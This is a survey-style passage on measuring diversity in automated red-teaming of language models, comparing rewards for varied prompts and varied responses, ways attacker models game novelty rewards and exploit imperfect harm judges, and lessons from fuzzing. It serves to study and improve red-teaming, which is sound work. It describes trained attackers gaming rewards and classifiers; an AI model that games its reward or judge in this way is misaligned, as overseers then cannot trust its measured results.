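CALM's prompts had much higher sentence diversity than the first attacker's but only half the topic diversity. CALM's printed examples repeatedly mention assassins, and the first attacker's repeatedly mention hackers. CALM's sentence diversity was only slightly below RedTopic's, but its topic diversity was about one-thirteenth of RedTopic's.

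RedTopic was trained to maximise topic diversity, so its lead on that measure is unsurprising. When Ding and colleagues added the same topic reward to CALM, CALM's topic diversity rose from 1.07 to 3.64, but its success rate fell from 82.7 to 51.75 per cent. Much of the remaining difference seems to come from RedTopic's starting material. RedTopic writes each attack around a snippet from Reddit, and a separate reward keeps the target model's response close to that snippet. Without that reward, RedTopic's topic diversity dropped to 2.79.

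The sets also differ in size. Each attacker made 10,240 attempts, so the success rates imply about 8,500 successes for CALM and 2,400 for RedTopic. Nearest neighbours tend to be closer in a larger set, which lowers CALM's score even if its attacks cover the same range. Comparing samples of equal size would remove this effect, though it is unlikely to explain a thirteen-fold gap. On one of the seven target models, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen, CALM scored higher than RedTopic (7.98 versus 6.57).

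Ding and colleagues combine success with variety by adding up the diversity scores of all successful attacks and dividing by the number of attempts. On GPT-4o this gives 3.23 per hundred attempts for RedTopic and 0.88 for CALM. They interpret the result as the number of distinct vulnerabilities found, but a sum of distances is not a count. Eighty successes scoring 0.05 each add up to 4, while ten scoring 0.30 each add up to 3, so many near-copies can score higher than a few quite different attacks.

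Two other results support the claim that RedTopic reaches more kinds of harm. Its successful attacks were spread more evenly over a standard list of 12 harm categories than those of the other attackers that choose their own topics. Its prompts also worked better as training data. A small model based on GPT-2 refused about 25 per cent more attacks from two outside test sets after training on RedTopic's prompts than after training on a rival's. Like the cross-attack test, this second result shows how useful the prompts are, not what the responses contain.

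A more basic limit of the paired embedding is that a change in the score could come from the prompt, the response or both, and Ding and colleagues don't report the two separately. LLaMA-Guard is also trained to recognise kinds of harm, so its representation may discard important differences between responses of the same kind. For example, two quite different pieces of malware could have nearly identical embeddings.

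### Success and variety

Ding and colleagues conclude that, among earlier methods, topic diversity falls as the success rate rises. Tava found a similar pattern for the attacks. After 12 rounds of training, each with two attacker updates, the attackers in three runs kept 61 to 63 per cent of their original spread, while first-try success against the original target model rose by 58 to 81 percentage points. The list of harmful behaviours was fixed, so the attackers converged on fewer ways of asking for the same things. Tava didn't measure whether the harmful answers also became less varied.

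Padmakumar and colleagues found the reverse among their trained attackers, where the more successful ones also tended to produce more varied successful attacks for each goal. An untrained model was still slightly more varied than the best trained one. Higher success therefore doesn't always come with less variety, and the relation may depend on the training method and on whether the attacker can choose its own goals.

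### Evidence that varied inputs vary the outputs

The clearest evidence in favour of prompt diversity comes from ordinary software testing. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications*, Yoon, Feldt and Yoo (2025) used 46 prompt templates for tasks such as arithmetic, logical reasoning and text classification. Each template has blanks that a tester can fill with many inputs. Running every input is expensive, so they looked for a better way to choose a subset than picking at random.

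Their method repeatedly samples candidate inputs and picks the one whose closest already chosen input is farthest away. They tried three distances. One compares embeddings, one compares two-unit sequences, and the third, normalised compression distance, is based on how much space a compression program saves by compressing two texts together instead of separately. Texts that share much material compress well together and count as close.

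The researchers then counted the unique words in the outputs, which came from GPT-4o or its smaller version. Choosing inputs by compression distance produced an average of 9.5 per cent more unique words than choosing them at random, and up to 42 per cent more. The gains were 5.2 per cent when inputs were chosen by two-unit sequences and 4.8 per cent when they were chosen by embedding distance. All three gains were statistically significant, so choosing more varied inputs made the outputs more varied by this measure. Embedding distance, the method closest to the usual measure of prompt diversity in red-teaming, helped least.

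Part of the gain may come from wording repeated from the inputs. The outputs included the model's step-by-step reasoning, which often repeats names and details from the question, so more varied vocabulary in the inputs would produce more varied vocabulary in the outputs even if the reasoning were the same. Output length could also contribute, because longer outputs have room for more unique words.

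Choosing varied inputs also helped find wrong answers sooner, although not consistently. Yoon and colleagues used a score out of 100 that is higher when failures appear earlier, with random order getting about 50. Compression distance improved the score by 7.24 per cent on average. It reached 82.6 on a task about following directions but only 40.1 on one about coloured objects, where random order scored 48.6. The other two distances gave no significant improvement overall.

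This score counts every failure, including repeats. In two of the printed failures, for example, the model made the same mistake of classifying a company as a building because the text described its location. Yoon and colleagues consider such repetition useful because it can help a developer see the pattern behind a mistake.

None of these outputs was an attempt at harm, and a model with safety training may behave differently under attack. Its refusals, warnings and standard advice could make responses to varied prompts more alike than its answers to ordinary tasks. Still, the experiment is good evidence that prompt diversity and output diversity are related. Prompt diversity is better treated as a partial proxy, which can point in the right direction but miss much of the variation. The modest correlations between the diversity of test images and estimated faults in image classifiers support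 a similar view.

### Measuring the outputs on their own

*Reverse Constitutional AI* (2026), which describes a way of generating toxic data, embeds harmful responses without their prompts. It collects several responses to each prompt and computes the cosine similarity between every pair of response embeddings. It then combines the resulting diversity score with a measure of shared wording and a language model's assessment of how varied the strategies are. This shows that embedding responses separately is practical. But because the compared responses share a prompt, the embedding score corresponds to the sampling baseline, W, and can't show whether different prompts lead to different harms.

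*Endogenous Preferences as Vulnerability Signals* (2026) comes closer to that comparison, although it studies loss of usefulness instead of harmful content. Its attacks are triggers, fixed pieces of text that make a model perform worse when added to the end of ordinary tasks. The researchers cluster the triggers and the resulting outputs separately, then link the two sets of clusters. They had between 150 and 2,237 failures for each combination of model and trigger.

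Each trigger's failures on a given model were concentrated in a recurring group of outputs, even though the attack didn't specify how the model should fail. When the researchers pooled the failures from all six triggers, the largest group contained only 19.8 to 48.5 per cent of them, depending on the model. Three people also sorted 1,000 of the failures into six categories, and the most common kind differed between combinations of model and trigger.

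This suggests that the kind of prompt variety matters as well as the amount. Failures were similar across many tasks with the same trigger but differed when the trigger changed. An embedding of the complete prompt might change more with the task than with the trigger, because the task often makes up most of the text. Harmful responses may be less concentrated than these failures, since an attacker who requests a particular harm also influences the response's content.

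## Rewarding an attacker for varied responses

Researchers can also reward the attacker for eliciting varied responses, so that training favours prompts that elicit unusual responses as well as harmful ones. Training then also favours any trick that raises the score without exposing a new failure, so flaws in the diversity measure matter more than they do in an evaluation.

### Why plain reinforcement learning repeats itself

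An attacker rewarded only for harm gains nothing from finding a second failure once it has a reliable one. If one prompt has an average harm score of 0.91 and another 0.90, the attacker maximises its average reward by always sending the first.

Researchers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the language model that the attacker started as. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The best strategy then gives each prompt a probability proportional to

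p₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β)

where p₀(x) is the prompt's probability before training and r(x) is its average harm score. Hong and colleagues set β to 0.001. If the two prompts above started out equally likely, the first would end up e¹⁰ times as likely as the second, or about 22,000 times. Real training stops short of this optimum but pushes towards it. Raising β made the prompts more varied, but they then elicited fewer toxic responses.

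Hong and colleagues give examples from Dolly-v2-7B in which the responses to this kind of attacker also became very similar. They suggest that the reward favours prompts that elicit toxic responses consistently. A prompt could in principle elicit a different insult every time, but a reward for toxicity alone does not favour such a prompt.

### A reward based on the target model's embeddings

Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, trained one early OpenAI model, GPT-2-large, to attack a bigger one, GPT-2-xl. The reward combined a classifier's confidence that the response was toxic with a term for variety. They describe this term in words, as based on the cosine distances within a training batch between the target model's embeddings of the attack prompts. For a batch of m prompts, one way to write it is

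T(xᵢ) = 1/(m − 1) × Σ (1 − cos(h(xᵢ), h(xⱼ))), with the sum running over every other prompt xⱼ in the batch

Here h(x) is the target model's embedding of prompt x, not of its response to x, so this reward is for prompt diversity.

The reward may still carry a little information about the responses. In an earlier step, Casper and colleagues embed sentences using the target model's last layer at the last token. If the reward uses the same embedding for prompts, each prompt's vector determines the probabilities of the response's first token, although the rest of the response can still vary.

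With the variety term, 31 per cent of GPT-2-xl's responses were classified as toxic on average, compared with under 1 per cent of the text it produced without attack prompts. Without the term, the attacker wrote prompts made almost entirely of the words "would" and "you", and none of the responses were toxic. In a second experiment, the attacker tried to make a version of GPT-3 state obvious falsehoods. Without the variety term, 61 of 100 sampled prompts were identical.

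Even with the diversity term in the reward, Casper and colleagues saw some repetition. All five printed prompts from one GPT-3 run begin with Republicans accusing someone. The GPT-2-xl responses, however, were more diverse in topic than the prompts that elicited them, even though the term rewarded varied prompts.

### Comparing two diversity rewards

Hong and colleagues compared three ways of training a small GPT-2 model as an attacker:

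- The plain attacker earned reward only for toxic responses, minus the penalty for drifting.
- The TDiv attacker had an extra term, credited to Casper and colleagues, for the average distance between embeddings in the current batch.
- The curiosity attacker, their own method, earned extra reward for prompts unlike any it had written earlier in training. They measured this novelty by both shared wording and embeddings, and added a bonus for randomness.

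Hong and colleagues describe the TDiv term as rewarding varied responses, which is not how Casper and colleagues describe it. Two details suggest that Hong and colleagues used response embeddings. They call the term inapplicable to an image generator because the generator's responses are images. The TDiv prompts they print also mostly repeat one question, which a reward for varied prompts should have discouraged. Neither detail is conclusive, and if they used prompt embeddings, the comparison doesn't test a reward for varied responses.

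The main experiments used three target models and three random seeds for each method. The main text reports diversity scores only for prompts, but the appendix also reports them for responses from Dolly-v2-7B and two other target models.

| Target model | Prompts generated | Toxic responses | Highest prompt diversity | Highest response diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, continuing film reviews | 100,000 | Similar for all three attackers | Curiosity | Not given |
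| GPT2-alpaca | 40,000 | Curiosity highest | Curiosity | Not given |
| Dolly-v2-7B | 40,000 | Curiosity highest | Curiosity | Curiosity |
| Vicuna-7B | 120,000 | TDiv above curiosity | Curiosity | Curiosity |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | 120,000 | TDiv above curiosity | Curiosity | Curiosity |

For the last two target models, the curiosity attacker found around 50,000 unique prompts whose responses scored above 0.9 for toxicity, while the other attackers generally found around 500. These counts treat every different string as a unique prompt, so they are weak evidence of how many distinct failures the attackers found.

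Hong and colleagues were surprised that the TDiv attacker didn't have the highest response diversity. They suggest that it compared responses only within the current batch, so it could elicit the same set again in later batches. This could explain why it fell behind an attacker that kept eliciting new responses, but not why its responses on Vicuna-7B were almost identical. Apart from chance variation, pooling equal-sized batches can't bring the mean distance between responses below the average within the batches, so an attacker that kept repeating one varied batch would still have a fairly high score. More likely, the toxicity reward outweighed the variety term, or the variety came from responses that weren't toxic enough to count.

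The comparison can't establish that rewarding prompts works better than rewarding responses, because the two methods differ in other ways. The curiosity attacker compared each prompt with its whole training history and also had a wording measure and a bonus for randomness. Any of these differences could explain its advantage.

The curiosity attacker's response diversity may also have been higher because the model repeated parts of the prompts. Hong and colleagues note that Dolly-v2-7B tends to continue a prompt instead of following it. Eight of the nine printed responses to the curiosity attacker repeat a phrase from the prompt near the beginning. For example, one prompt mentions a woman taller than her husband, and the response opens with "A woman who is taller than her husband". When responses repeat the prompt, varied prompts will produce varied responses even if the model adds nothing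 new.

The measured scores favour the curiosity attacker on both prompt diversity and response diversity. They are stronger evidence than the hand-picked TDiv examples, in which the prompts are nearly identical and the responses vary more.

### Prompts that have already been tested

Hong and colleagues object that a reward for varied responses doesn't encourage new prompts, because a prompt that provokes diverse responses earns the reward even if the attacker has already tested it extensively.

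This is a serious problem if the goal is to find as many successful prompts as possible, which is how they define red-teaming. It matters less to a developer who wants to find failures, because a new harm is a new finding even when the prompt is familiar. If the cinema's chatbot names the butler the first 99 times it is asked a question and reveals the hundredth time that the detective dies, the developer has found a second leak.

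Extensive testing of a prompt can still miss harmful responses. If a harmful response appears in 1 per cent of draws, there is a 37 per cent chance that it won't appear in 100 independent draws.

If a known prompt produces new harms by chance, the developer can run it more often without training an attacker. A trained attacker is useful for finding prompts that make different harms likely. Comparing each response with all earlier responses, instead of only the current batch, would address much of this objection to rewarding varied responses, because a known prompt would earn little extra reward once its usual responses were in the history.

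### How the reward can be gamed

#### Sampling noise

The attacker can send one prompt repeatedly and earn reward for the random differences between the responses. These differences can be large. In Casper and colleagues' GPT-3 run without the variety term, one prompt appears twice among the five printed examples. It elicited a fragment about a homeland security camp the first time and a list of exercise and beauty terms the second. A measure of response diversity could give this attacker a high score even though most of its prompts were identical.

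To reduce the reward an attacker earns from sampling noise, the researcher can draw several responses to each prompt, average their embeddings, and reward the distance between different prompts' averages. If responses to the same prompt are typically 0.40 apart, two single responses to it earn 0.40 from noise alone. With averages of five responses, noise contributes about 0.40/5 = 0.08 to half the squared distance between the averages, and the researcher can subtract that amount.

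This requires about five times as many calls to the target model during training. It also barely rewards a rare new harm, because one unusual response has little effect on the average. The researcher should therefore save every harmful response for later clustering, regardless of its reward. Setting the target model's temperature to zero requires fewer calls, but it misses failures that appear only in some samples.

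#### Repeated outliers

Rewarding an attacker for a new response's average distance from all earlier responses doesn't prevent repetition. Suppose a response has a distance of 1 from each of 10,000 earlier ones. After the attacker has elicited it 100 times, its average distance is still 10,000/10,100, or about 0.99, so another copy earns almost the full reward.

In *DiveR-CT*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) identified this problem in the curiosity reward for prompts. They instead compare each new prompt with its k nearest neighbours among the earlier ones. The same rule works for responses. With k = 5, the outlier's reward falls to 0.8 after one copy and to zero after five.

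#### Incoherent text

Nonsense can earn a high novelty score because it tends to be unlike other text. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that some novelty rewards count improbable words as useful exploration, so a model can raise its score with incoherent output. To exploit this, a red-teaming attacker would have to find prompts that make the target model incoherent, and the early models in these experiments often produced broken text even without such a reward.

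Hong and colleagues penalise gibberish in their instruction-following experiments, but only in the prompts. A reward for varied responses needs a similar check on the responses. A minimum threshold is safer than a bonus, because a bonus would encourage the attacker to pursue fluency for its own sake. Zhao and colleagues use such a threshold for prompts. The check must still allow harmful responses with poor grammar.

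#### New packaging for the same harm

The attacker can also earn a novelty reward by changing only the style of the response, for example by getting the cinema's chatbot to name the butler in a sea shanty and then in a police report.

One safeguard is to embed a short summary of the harmful content instead of the full response. Another is to sort responses into groups, one for each distinct failure, and reduce the reward as a group grows. A common formula in reinforcement learning is 1/√n, where n is the number of responses in the group so far, including the current one. The first response in a group then earns 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. The grouping has to be reliable, because an attacker can earn the full reward again by finding wording that the method mistakes for a new failure.

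The attacker can also put the harmful content in the prompt and get the target model to repeat it. *CALM* (Zheng, Wang et al., 2025) limits this in one task by giving the main reward only when the prompt is not toxic and the response is. Applying the same condition to the novelty reward would prevent the attacker from earning it by supplying new insults for the model to copy. It would also exclude some real failures, such as when a model readily expands on an abusive message.

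#### Varied responses that aren't harmful

If an attacker's reward adds a novelty score to a harm score, a novel but harmless response can receive a higher reward than a harmful one. Suppose a near-copy of an earlier harmful response scores 0.9 for harm and 0.05 for novelty, while an unrelated harmless response scores 0.1 for harm and 0.9 for novelty. With equal weights, the reward is 0.95 for the harmful response and 1.00 for the harmless one.

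The most direct safeguard is to count novelty only among responses that the judge accepts:

reward = R(y) + λ × 1[R(y) ≥ τ] × N(y)

N(y) is the average distance from y to its k nearest neighbours among earlier accepted responses, and λ is the weight on novelty. With λ = 1 and a threshold of 0.5, the harmful response still earns 0.95, but the harmless one now earns 0.10.

*CDE* (2025), which is about language-model training in general, caps the novelty bonus relative to the main reward. A cap of half the harm score would limit the harmless response's total reward to 0.15, without a sharp cut-off at the threshold.

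Zhao and colleagues also use a threshold for harm, but theirs applies to the average across responses. Their attacker maximises variety subject to this minimum, and training automatically puts more weight on harm when the average falls too low. They don't want the attacker to prefer a response that scores 0.96 to one that scores 0.83, since the classifier is an imperfect guide to which is worse. Rewarding response novelty would still require excluding individual harmless responses. Otherwise, the attacker could raise the average with very harmful near-copies and get its variety from harmless responses.

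### When the judge is wrong

Counting novelty only among accepted responses makes the judge's mistakes more rewarding for the attacker. A harmless response that the judge wrongly accepts as harmful may differ from the real failures in the history, in which case it earns a novelty bonus as well as a high harm score.

Casper and colleagues' second experiment shows how easily an attacker can learn to exploit a judge. They trained classifiers on three sets of labels to detect obvious falsehoods, then trained attackers against each classifier.

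| Source of the labels | Classified as false before attack | Classified as false after attack | What the responses were like |
|---|---|---|---|
| People reading GPT-3's statements | 30% | 74% | Often disfluent, sometimes political misinformation |
| CREAK, an existing dataset of true and false claims | 61% | 95% | Often toxic or violent, with no clear tendency to be false |
| ChatGPT reading GPT-3's statements | 17% | 76% | Toxic text or code-like nonsense, with no clear tendency to be false |

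The attacker for the CREAK classifier had the highest success rate but found no clear tendency towards falsehood. The classifier trained on human labels gave a better result, although it correctly identified only 44 per cent of the false statements in a validation set.

Checking the results with a judge not used in training can expose some of this. In Hong and colleagues' study, their classifier's scores correlated at 0.95 and 0.92 with those of two other toxicity classifiers, so it is unlikely that the attackers mainly exploited quirks of one classifier. But similar classifiers can share mistakes, so people should also read a sample of the accepted responses, especially those with the highest novelty scores.

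### Finding the first failures

A novelty bonus given only for harmful responses can't guide an attacker that hasn't yet elicited any. Two of the four plain attackers that Hong and colleagues trained against GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct wrote varied prompts but failed to find successful ones, so they would rarely have received this bonus.

Rewarding prompt novelty is useful at this stage because it encourages exploration before the first success, which is a reason Zheng and colleagues give for rewarding unfamiliar tokens in the attacker's prompts. Using both rewards therefore makes sense, since prompt novelty matters early on and response novelty matters more as harmful responses accumulate. The curiosity attacker's results also suggest that exploring new prompts can itself lead to more varied responses.

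Each extra reward makes training harder to balance. When Padmakumar and colleagues added a reward for varied attacks, the attacker in some cases became more varied and succeeded more often in settings unlike those it was trained in. But training was less stable, and some runs collapsed and produced very poor attackers. Hong and colleagues warn that the weight of the novelty reward needs tuning so that it doesn't dominate.

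*Active Attacks* retrains the target model during the search, which also pushes the attacker toward new attacks. However, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* found that such updates only delayed the loss of attack diversity, and their effect had disappeared by iteration 24.

### What later methods reward

Many later methods still reward variety in the prompts. *RedRFT* (2025), a benchmark for attackers trained by reinforcement learning, describes bonuses for a whole prompt and for individual tokens as the attacker writes them. *CALM*, *DiveR-CT* and Beutel and colleagues' method also reward novel prompts.

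Two methods take the response into account indirectly. Wang and colleagues argue that varied embeddings don't necessarily produce varied harms or attack styles, so they reward the attacker for reaching specified combinations of harm and attack style. RedTopic rewards topic diversity. Both methods assess the prompt and response together, so a change in the prompt could earn the reward even if the response stayed the same. Neither method isolates the effect of rewarding varied responses.

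## Whether varied failures should be the main target of red-teaming metrics

Researchers can reward an attacker for varied prompts, varied responses or both, and they face the same choice when they report results. Software testers met a similar problem much earlier, because a program can fail thousands of times for one reason. Testers have an advantage over red-teamers because they can rerun old tests after a programmer fixes a bug and see which failures it had caused.

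### The case for counting failures

A developer reads a red-teaming report to find out what to repair. If a thousand varied prompts all get the cinema's chatbot to name the butler, the report will show a thousand successes and high prompt diversity, but the developer learns of only one leak. The other 999 prompts show that the leak is easy to reach, but they used up attempts that might have found a second one.

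He, Yang and colleagues (2024) make the same argument about software that controls vehicles and aircraft in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*. They argue that finding duplicate crashes wastes computation that could have uncovered new bugs. Their method favours starting scenarios that lead to unfamiliar sequences of events, which depend partly on what the tested system does. After they used the crashes to repair the tested systems, a second run found 73 per cent fewer faults. The crashes were useful for repair, but this comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from their variety.

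#### Output uniqueness

More direct evidence for looking at outputs comes from web application testing. In *Coverage and fault detection of the output-uniqueness test selection criteria*, Alshahwan and Harman (2014) studied whether testers should choose tests that make a program produce outputs it hasn't produced before. Testers can apply this rule without seeing the program's code.

The usual alternative, coverage, requires the code and measures how much of the program the tests run, counted in single statements, branches (the possible outcomes of each condition) or whole paths. In Alshahwan's *Output Diversity as a Test Selection Criterion*, output uniqueness had average correlations of 0.85 with statement coverage, 0.83 with branch coverage and 0.97 with path coverage across six web applications. It found 92 per cent of the real faults that branch coverage found, and "a further 47%" that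 coverage-based methods missed, although the summary doesn't make clear what total the 47 per cent refers to.

Feldt, Poulding and colleagues (2015) note in *Test Set Diameter* that the uniqueness measures are all binary. Each measure checks whether parts of two web pages are equal. A language model can word the same leak differently every time, so almost every response would count as unique under this rule. Red-teamers therefore have to group the responses before measuring uniqueness.

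The study used its rule to find new outputs of every kind, correct or faulty, because unfamiliar behaviour may lead to a fault. The closest equivalent in red-teaming would be an attacker that looks for unfamiliar responses even when they are harmless. The result therefore supports using response diversity to guide the search more directly than it supports using it to score the harmful responses found.

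#### Merging duplicate crashes

A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and saves those that make it crash. One run can save thousands, so testers merge the crashes that seem to share a bug. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018) describes the common rules for doing this. Stack hashing compares the functions that were active when the program crashed. AFL, a widely used fuzzer, compares the routes that the program took through its code. It counts a crash as unique if the run included a jump between pieces of code that was in no earlier crashing run, or lacked a jump that was in all of them.

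Klees, Ruef and colleagues checked both rules against real bugs in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018). They had 57,142 inputs that crashed an old version of cxxfilt, a small developer tool, and that AFL classified as unique. Programmers had since fixed most of the bugs, so the researchers built 812 later versions of the tool and ran every input on each one. If two inputs stopped causing crashes after the same fix, the same bug had caused both crashes. The researchers also read each fix to make sure that it repaired only one bug.

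Nine fixes accounted for all but about 100 of the inputs. AFL's rule had overcounted the bugs by a factor of more than 6,300, and stack hashing by a factor of 66.

The overcount also made one fuzzer look like a clear improvement on another. AFLFast, a modified version of AFL, found significantly more "unique" crashes than the original, but only slightly more bugs per run, and the difference in bugs was not statistically significant (p = 0.066). *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021) recommends comparing fuzzers on programs whose bugs the testers already know.

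Successful attack prompts resemble crashing inputs, so these results are a strong reason not to treat the number of successful prompts as the number of failures, even after removing near-duplicates. Klees and colleagues suggest reporting bugs as the primary measure and code coverage as a secondary one, since the link between the two may be weak. Prompt diversity could likewise be a secondary measure in a search for failures.

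But Klees and colleagues counted the causes of crashes rather than their outputs. Crashes tend to look alike from outside because the program stops, so a tester who grouped them by visible output might have counted all nine bugs as one. Fuzzing therefore supports counting harmful responses only where different responses have different causes.

### The case against

Merging failures that look alike can hide a weakness that still needs repair. Klees and colleagues give the example of two faulty functions that both corrupt a piece of text and pass it to the same later function, where the program crashes. A stack hash based on only the last two active functions treats the crashes as one bug. In their experiment, about 16 per cent of the stack hashes matched crashes from more than one bug. One bug appeared in only two inputs, and both had hashes shared with other bugs, so merging could have removed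 all trace of it.

The same can happen to a developer who keeps one example of each distinct failure. If a verse prompt and a French prompt both get the chatbot to name the butler, the developer might keep only the verse prompt, train the chatbot to refuse it and declare the leak fixed, while the French prompt still works. The developer can avoid this by listing every successful prompt under its failure, but a count of failures alone would still leave out the French prompt.

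A second argument is that many defences act on prompts. A model trained to refuse, or a filter that screens incoming messages, has to handle wording that no tester tried. Finding many different prompts that produce the same response is useful for building such defences, so Hong and colleagues' complaint that a reward for varied responses doesn't encourage new prompts matters more here.

Testers can also measure the variety of inputs before running anything. Feldt and colleagues did this for sets of test inputs, using Cohen and Vitányi's extension of normalised compression distance from pairs of texts to whole sets. Yoon and colleagues later used normalised compression distance on prompt templates. On four programs, the sets Feldt and colleagues chose this way ran more of the code than random sets did. On a program with deliberately planted faults, they also found more of the faults. The method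 tended to pick long inputs first, because those have more room to differ, so Feldt and colleagues also compared coverage using inputs of similar length. The experiment shows that varied inputs are better than random ones, but it doesn't compare them with varied outputs. A red-teamer needs the response for the judge anyway, so measuring inputs would mainly save running repetitive prompts on the target model.

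The third argument is that a benchmark can cause low response diversity. *CoFiBreak* takes all its harmful requests from two public lists, AdvBench and HarmBench. When the request specifies the harm, successful responses have little room to differ in content, whatever the attacker does. This is a good reason not to rank attackers by response diversity on such a benchmark, but a weaker reason to ignore the responses altogether, because a fixed list also limits which harms the test can find.

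### Varied prompts as training data

Zhao and colleagues' DiveR-CT experiment was an early test of whether varied attack prompts make better training data. They compared their attacker, which seeks variety once it reaches a minimum level of harm, with a plain attacker and Hong and colleagues' curiosity attacker. The attackers and the target were all GPT-2 models trained to follow instructions. Each attacker wrote 512,000 prompts per run, with three runs per method.

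The safety-training test used these three sets of prompts. The last column uses a Vendi score rescaled to lie below 1.

| Attacker | Attack success rate | Prompt diversity, from embedding distances | Prompt diversity, Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 88.5% | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| Curiosity | 69.2% | 0.363 | 0.084 |
| DiveR-CT | 68.6% | 0.391 | 0.123 |

For each attacker, Zhao and colleagues kept the successful prompts and paired each one with a refusal picked at random from 50 that GPT-4 Turbo had written. They mixed these pairs with twice as many ordinary instructions and answers, to preserve the model's general ability, and retrained the original target model on the mixture. They then tested the retrained models on three outside collections of attack prompts.

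Models trained on the DiveR-CT prompts resisted these attacks best, followed by those trained on the curiosity attacker's prompts and then the plain attacker's. Performance on four general benchmarks mostly didn't suffer. But none of the four measures needless refusals, so some of the added resistance could have come from refusing too much.

The plain attacker had the highest success rate and produced the worst training data, which counts against using success rate alone. But its prompts were so repetitive that almost any variety would have helped. The comparison between DiveR-CT and the curiosity attacker is more informative, since their success rates were nearly equal. However, they differed in more than variety. For example, DiveR-CT's prompts were slightly longer and often asked for satire or exaggeration.

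The experiment supports prompt diversity specifically. Zhao and colleagues used the harmful responses to help select the prompts but left the responses out of the training data, and they measured the diversity of the prompts only. The result therefore can't show whether selecting for varied responses would have worked as well or better.

The later paper *Active Attacks* also treats the range of attacks as important, but argues that attackers trained for diversity often still settle on a few kinds of prompt, because a prompt that earns a high reward discourages further exploration. In its cross-attack test, the attacker with the higher success rate produced prompts that left more gaps after training.

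*Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) gives reason for caution about variety in general. It fine-tuned models on ordinary text written by other models, not on attack prompts. Text from a single source sometimes led to more harmful output than text from several sources, but the overall effect on safety was "less clear-cut" and depended on the size of the models that wrote the text and on how deceptive the test prompts were.

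### Which diversity matters for which purpose

A developer who wants to know which harms a model can produce should count distinct failures first. Prompt diversity helps find these failures, but measuring it does not replace counting them. The developer should also sample several responses to each prompt because, as Hajra and colleagues point out, some unsafe responses have a low probability.

The list also depends on which harms the judge can detect. When Zhao and colleagues replaced their toxicity classifier with Llama Guard 2, which covers more kinds of harm, DiveR-CT produced cybersecurity-related attacks that hadn't appeared before. The count is therefore a minimum for what the model can do, as long as a person has removed the judge's mistakes.

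Training data needs variety in both prompts and failures. If the data pairs prompts with refusals, the model learns from the prompts and not from the harmful responses, so prompt diversity matters more. The number of distinct failures is still a useful check on the collection. For example, a cinema with room for 500 prompts would probably do better with 20 ways of asking about each of 25 films than with 500 ways of asking about one. If the harmful responses go into the training data, their variety matters directly. Hajra and colleagues found a lower attack success rate after training on the most varied collection, which fits this view.

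Only prompt diversity matters when testing an input filter, because the filter screens each prompt before the model answers. A thousand different prompts that make the chatbot name the butler are a good test of whether the filter catches questions about the killer. The tester needs the responses only to confirm that each prompt is dangerous without the filter. The tester should also add harmless prompts to measure false alarms. Other kinds of question need their own sets of prompts, because a filter that catches every question about the killer may miss one about the detective's death.

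An output filter checks the response before the user sees it, so response diversity matters when testing one. A filter might catch "The butler did it" but miss the same fact in a sea shanty. Someone listing leaks can count those two responses as one failure, but someone testing the filter should measure the diversity of the complete responses, without removing stock wording or summarising the content. If the filter checks the prompt and response together, prompt diversity matters too.

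Success rate and prompt diversity are the right metrics for comparing attackers on one fixed, specific request, because the responses can't vary much in content. A broad request such as "Reveal something confidential" allows many harmful answers, so the number of distinct failures can also distinguish two attackers.

### Severity and frequency

Neither prompt diversity nor response diversity measures how bad a failure is. Suppose a chatbot reveals 40 different film endings and, once, a customer's card number. The card number counts as just one of 41 distinct failures, and among a thousand harmful responses it barely changes the mean distance between responses.

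The judge's score doesn't solve this problem. Zhao and colleagues note that classifier scores often represent confidence, so an obvious insult may score higher than a politely worded dangerous instruction. People, or a judge with a written severity scale, have to grade severity separately. Reporting the number of distinct failures at each severity level is safer than adding up severity points, because the total depends on how many points somebody chose to give each kind of failure. If an ending is worth one point and a card number is worth 30, for example, the 40 endings outweigh the card number.

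Frequency is harder to measure, because how often a failure appears in a test depends on the attacker. In Klees and colleagues' experiment, one bug accounted for 31,103 crashing inputs and another for two. Those counts reflect how easily the fuzzers reached each bug, not how much damage it could do.

How often a failure occurs in ordinary use depends on what users ask. If 10,000 people ask a question each month and the chatbot leaks an ending in 1 per cent of its answers to that question, about 100 of them will see the leak. A failure that requires a strange 300-word prompt may never occur by accident, although someone who knows the prompt can repeat it at will.

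Rewording the prompt gives some idea of which kind of failure it is. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) studies security flaws in programs that language models write and measures, among other things, whether the same flaw returns when someone paraphrases the request. A red-teamer could reword each successful prompt ten times and report how many versions still produce the failure. Ordinary users are more likely to encounter a failure that recurs across most rewordings.

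Rare failures also need the most careful checking, because a few mistakes by the judge can look like several new discoveries. In *Agentic Security* (2026), a testing tool reported a large number of successful attacks, but most turned out to be refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. The paper explains this with Bayes' rule. If π is the true success rate, η the share of real successes that the judge detects, and φ the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags, then the share of accepted responses that are truly harmful is

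πη / (πη + (1 − π)φ)

For judges that only look for certain phrases, the paper estimates η at about 0.9 and φ at about 0.3. If the true success rate were 10 per cent, only a quarter of the responses these judges accept would be harmful. If it were 1 per cent, only about 3 per cent would be. A person should therefore read every response that appears to show a grave failure, especially one that appears only once.

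### Reporting the measures together

Some recent work already separates several of these quantities. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes a testing tool that reports the success rate for each combination of vulnerability type and attack. For every attempt, the tool also records the original prompt, the altered version, the response and the judge's verdict. Other researchers can use these records to regroup the responses under a different rule for which ones count as the same.

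*Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* tries to predict the flaws in a program and reports success, coverage and precision separately. A prediction succeeds if at least one predicted flaw is real, while coverage is the share of known flaws that it includes. Predicting one flaw out of ten therefore counts as a full success but gives only 10 per cent coverage. A security scanner supplies the list of flaws needed to calculate coverage, but red-teamers have no such list for a language model.

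#### ASPIRE

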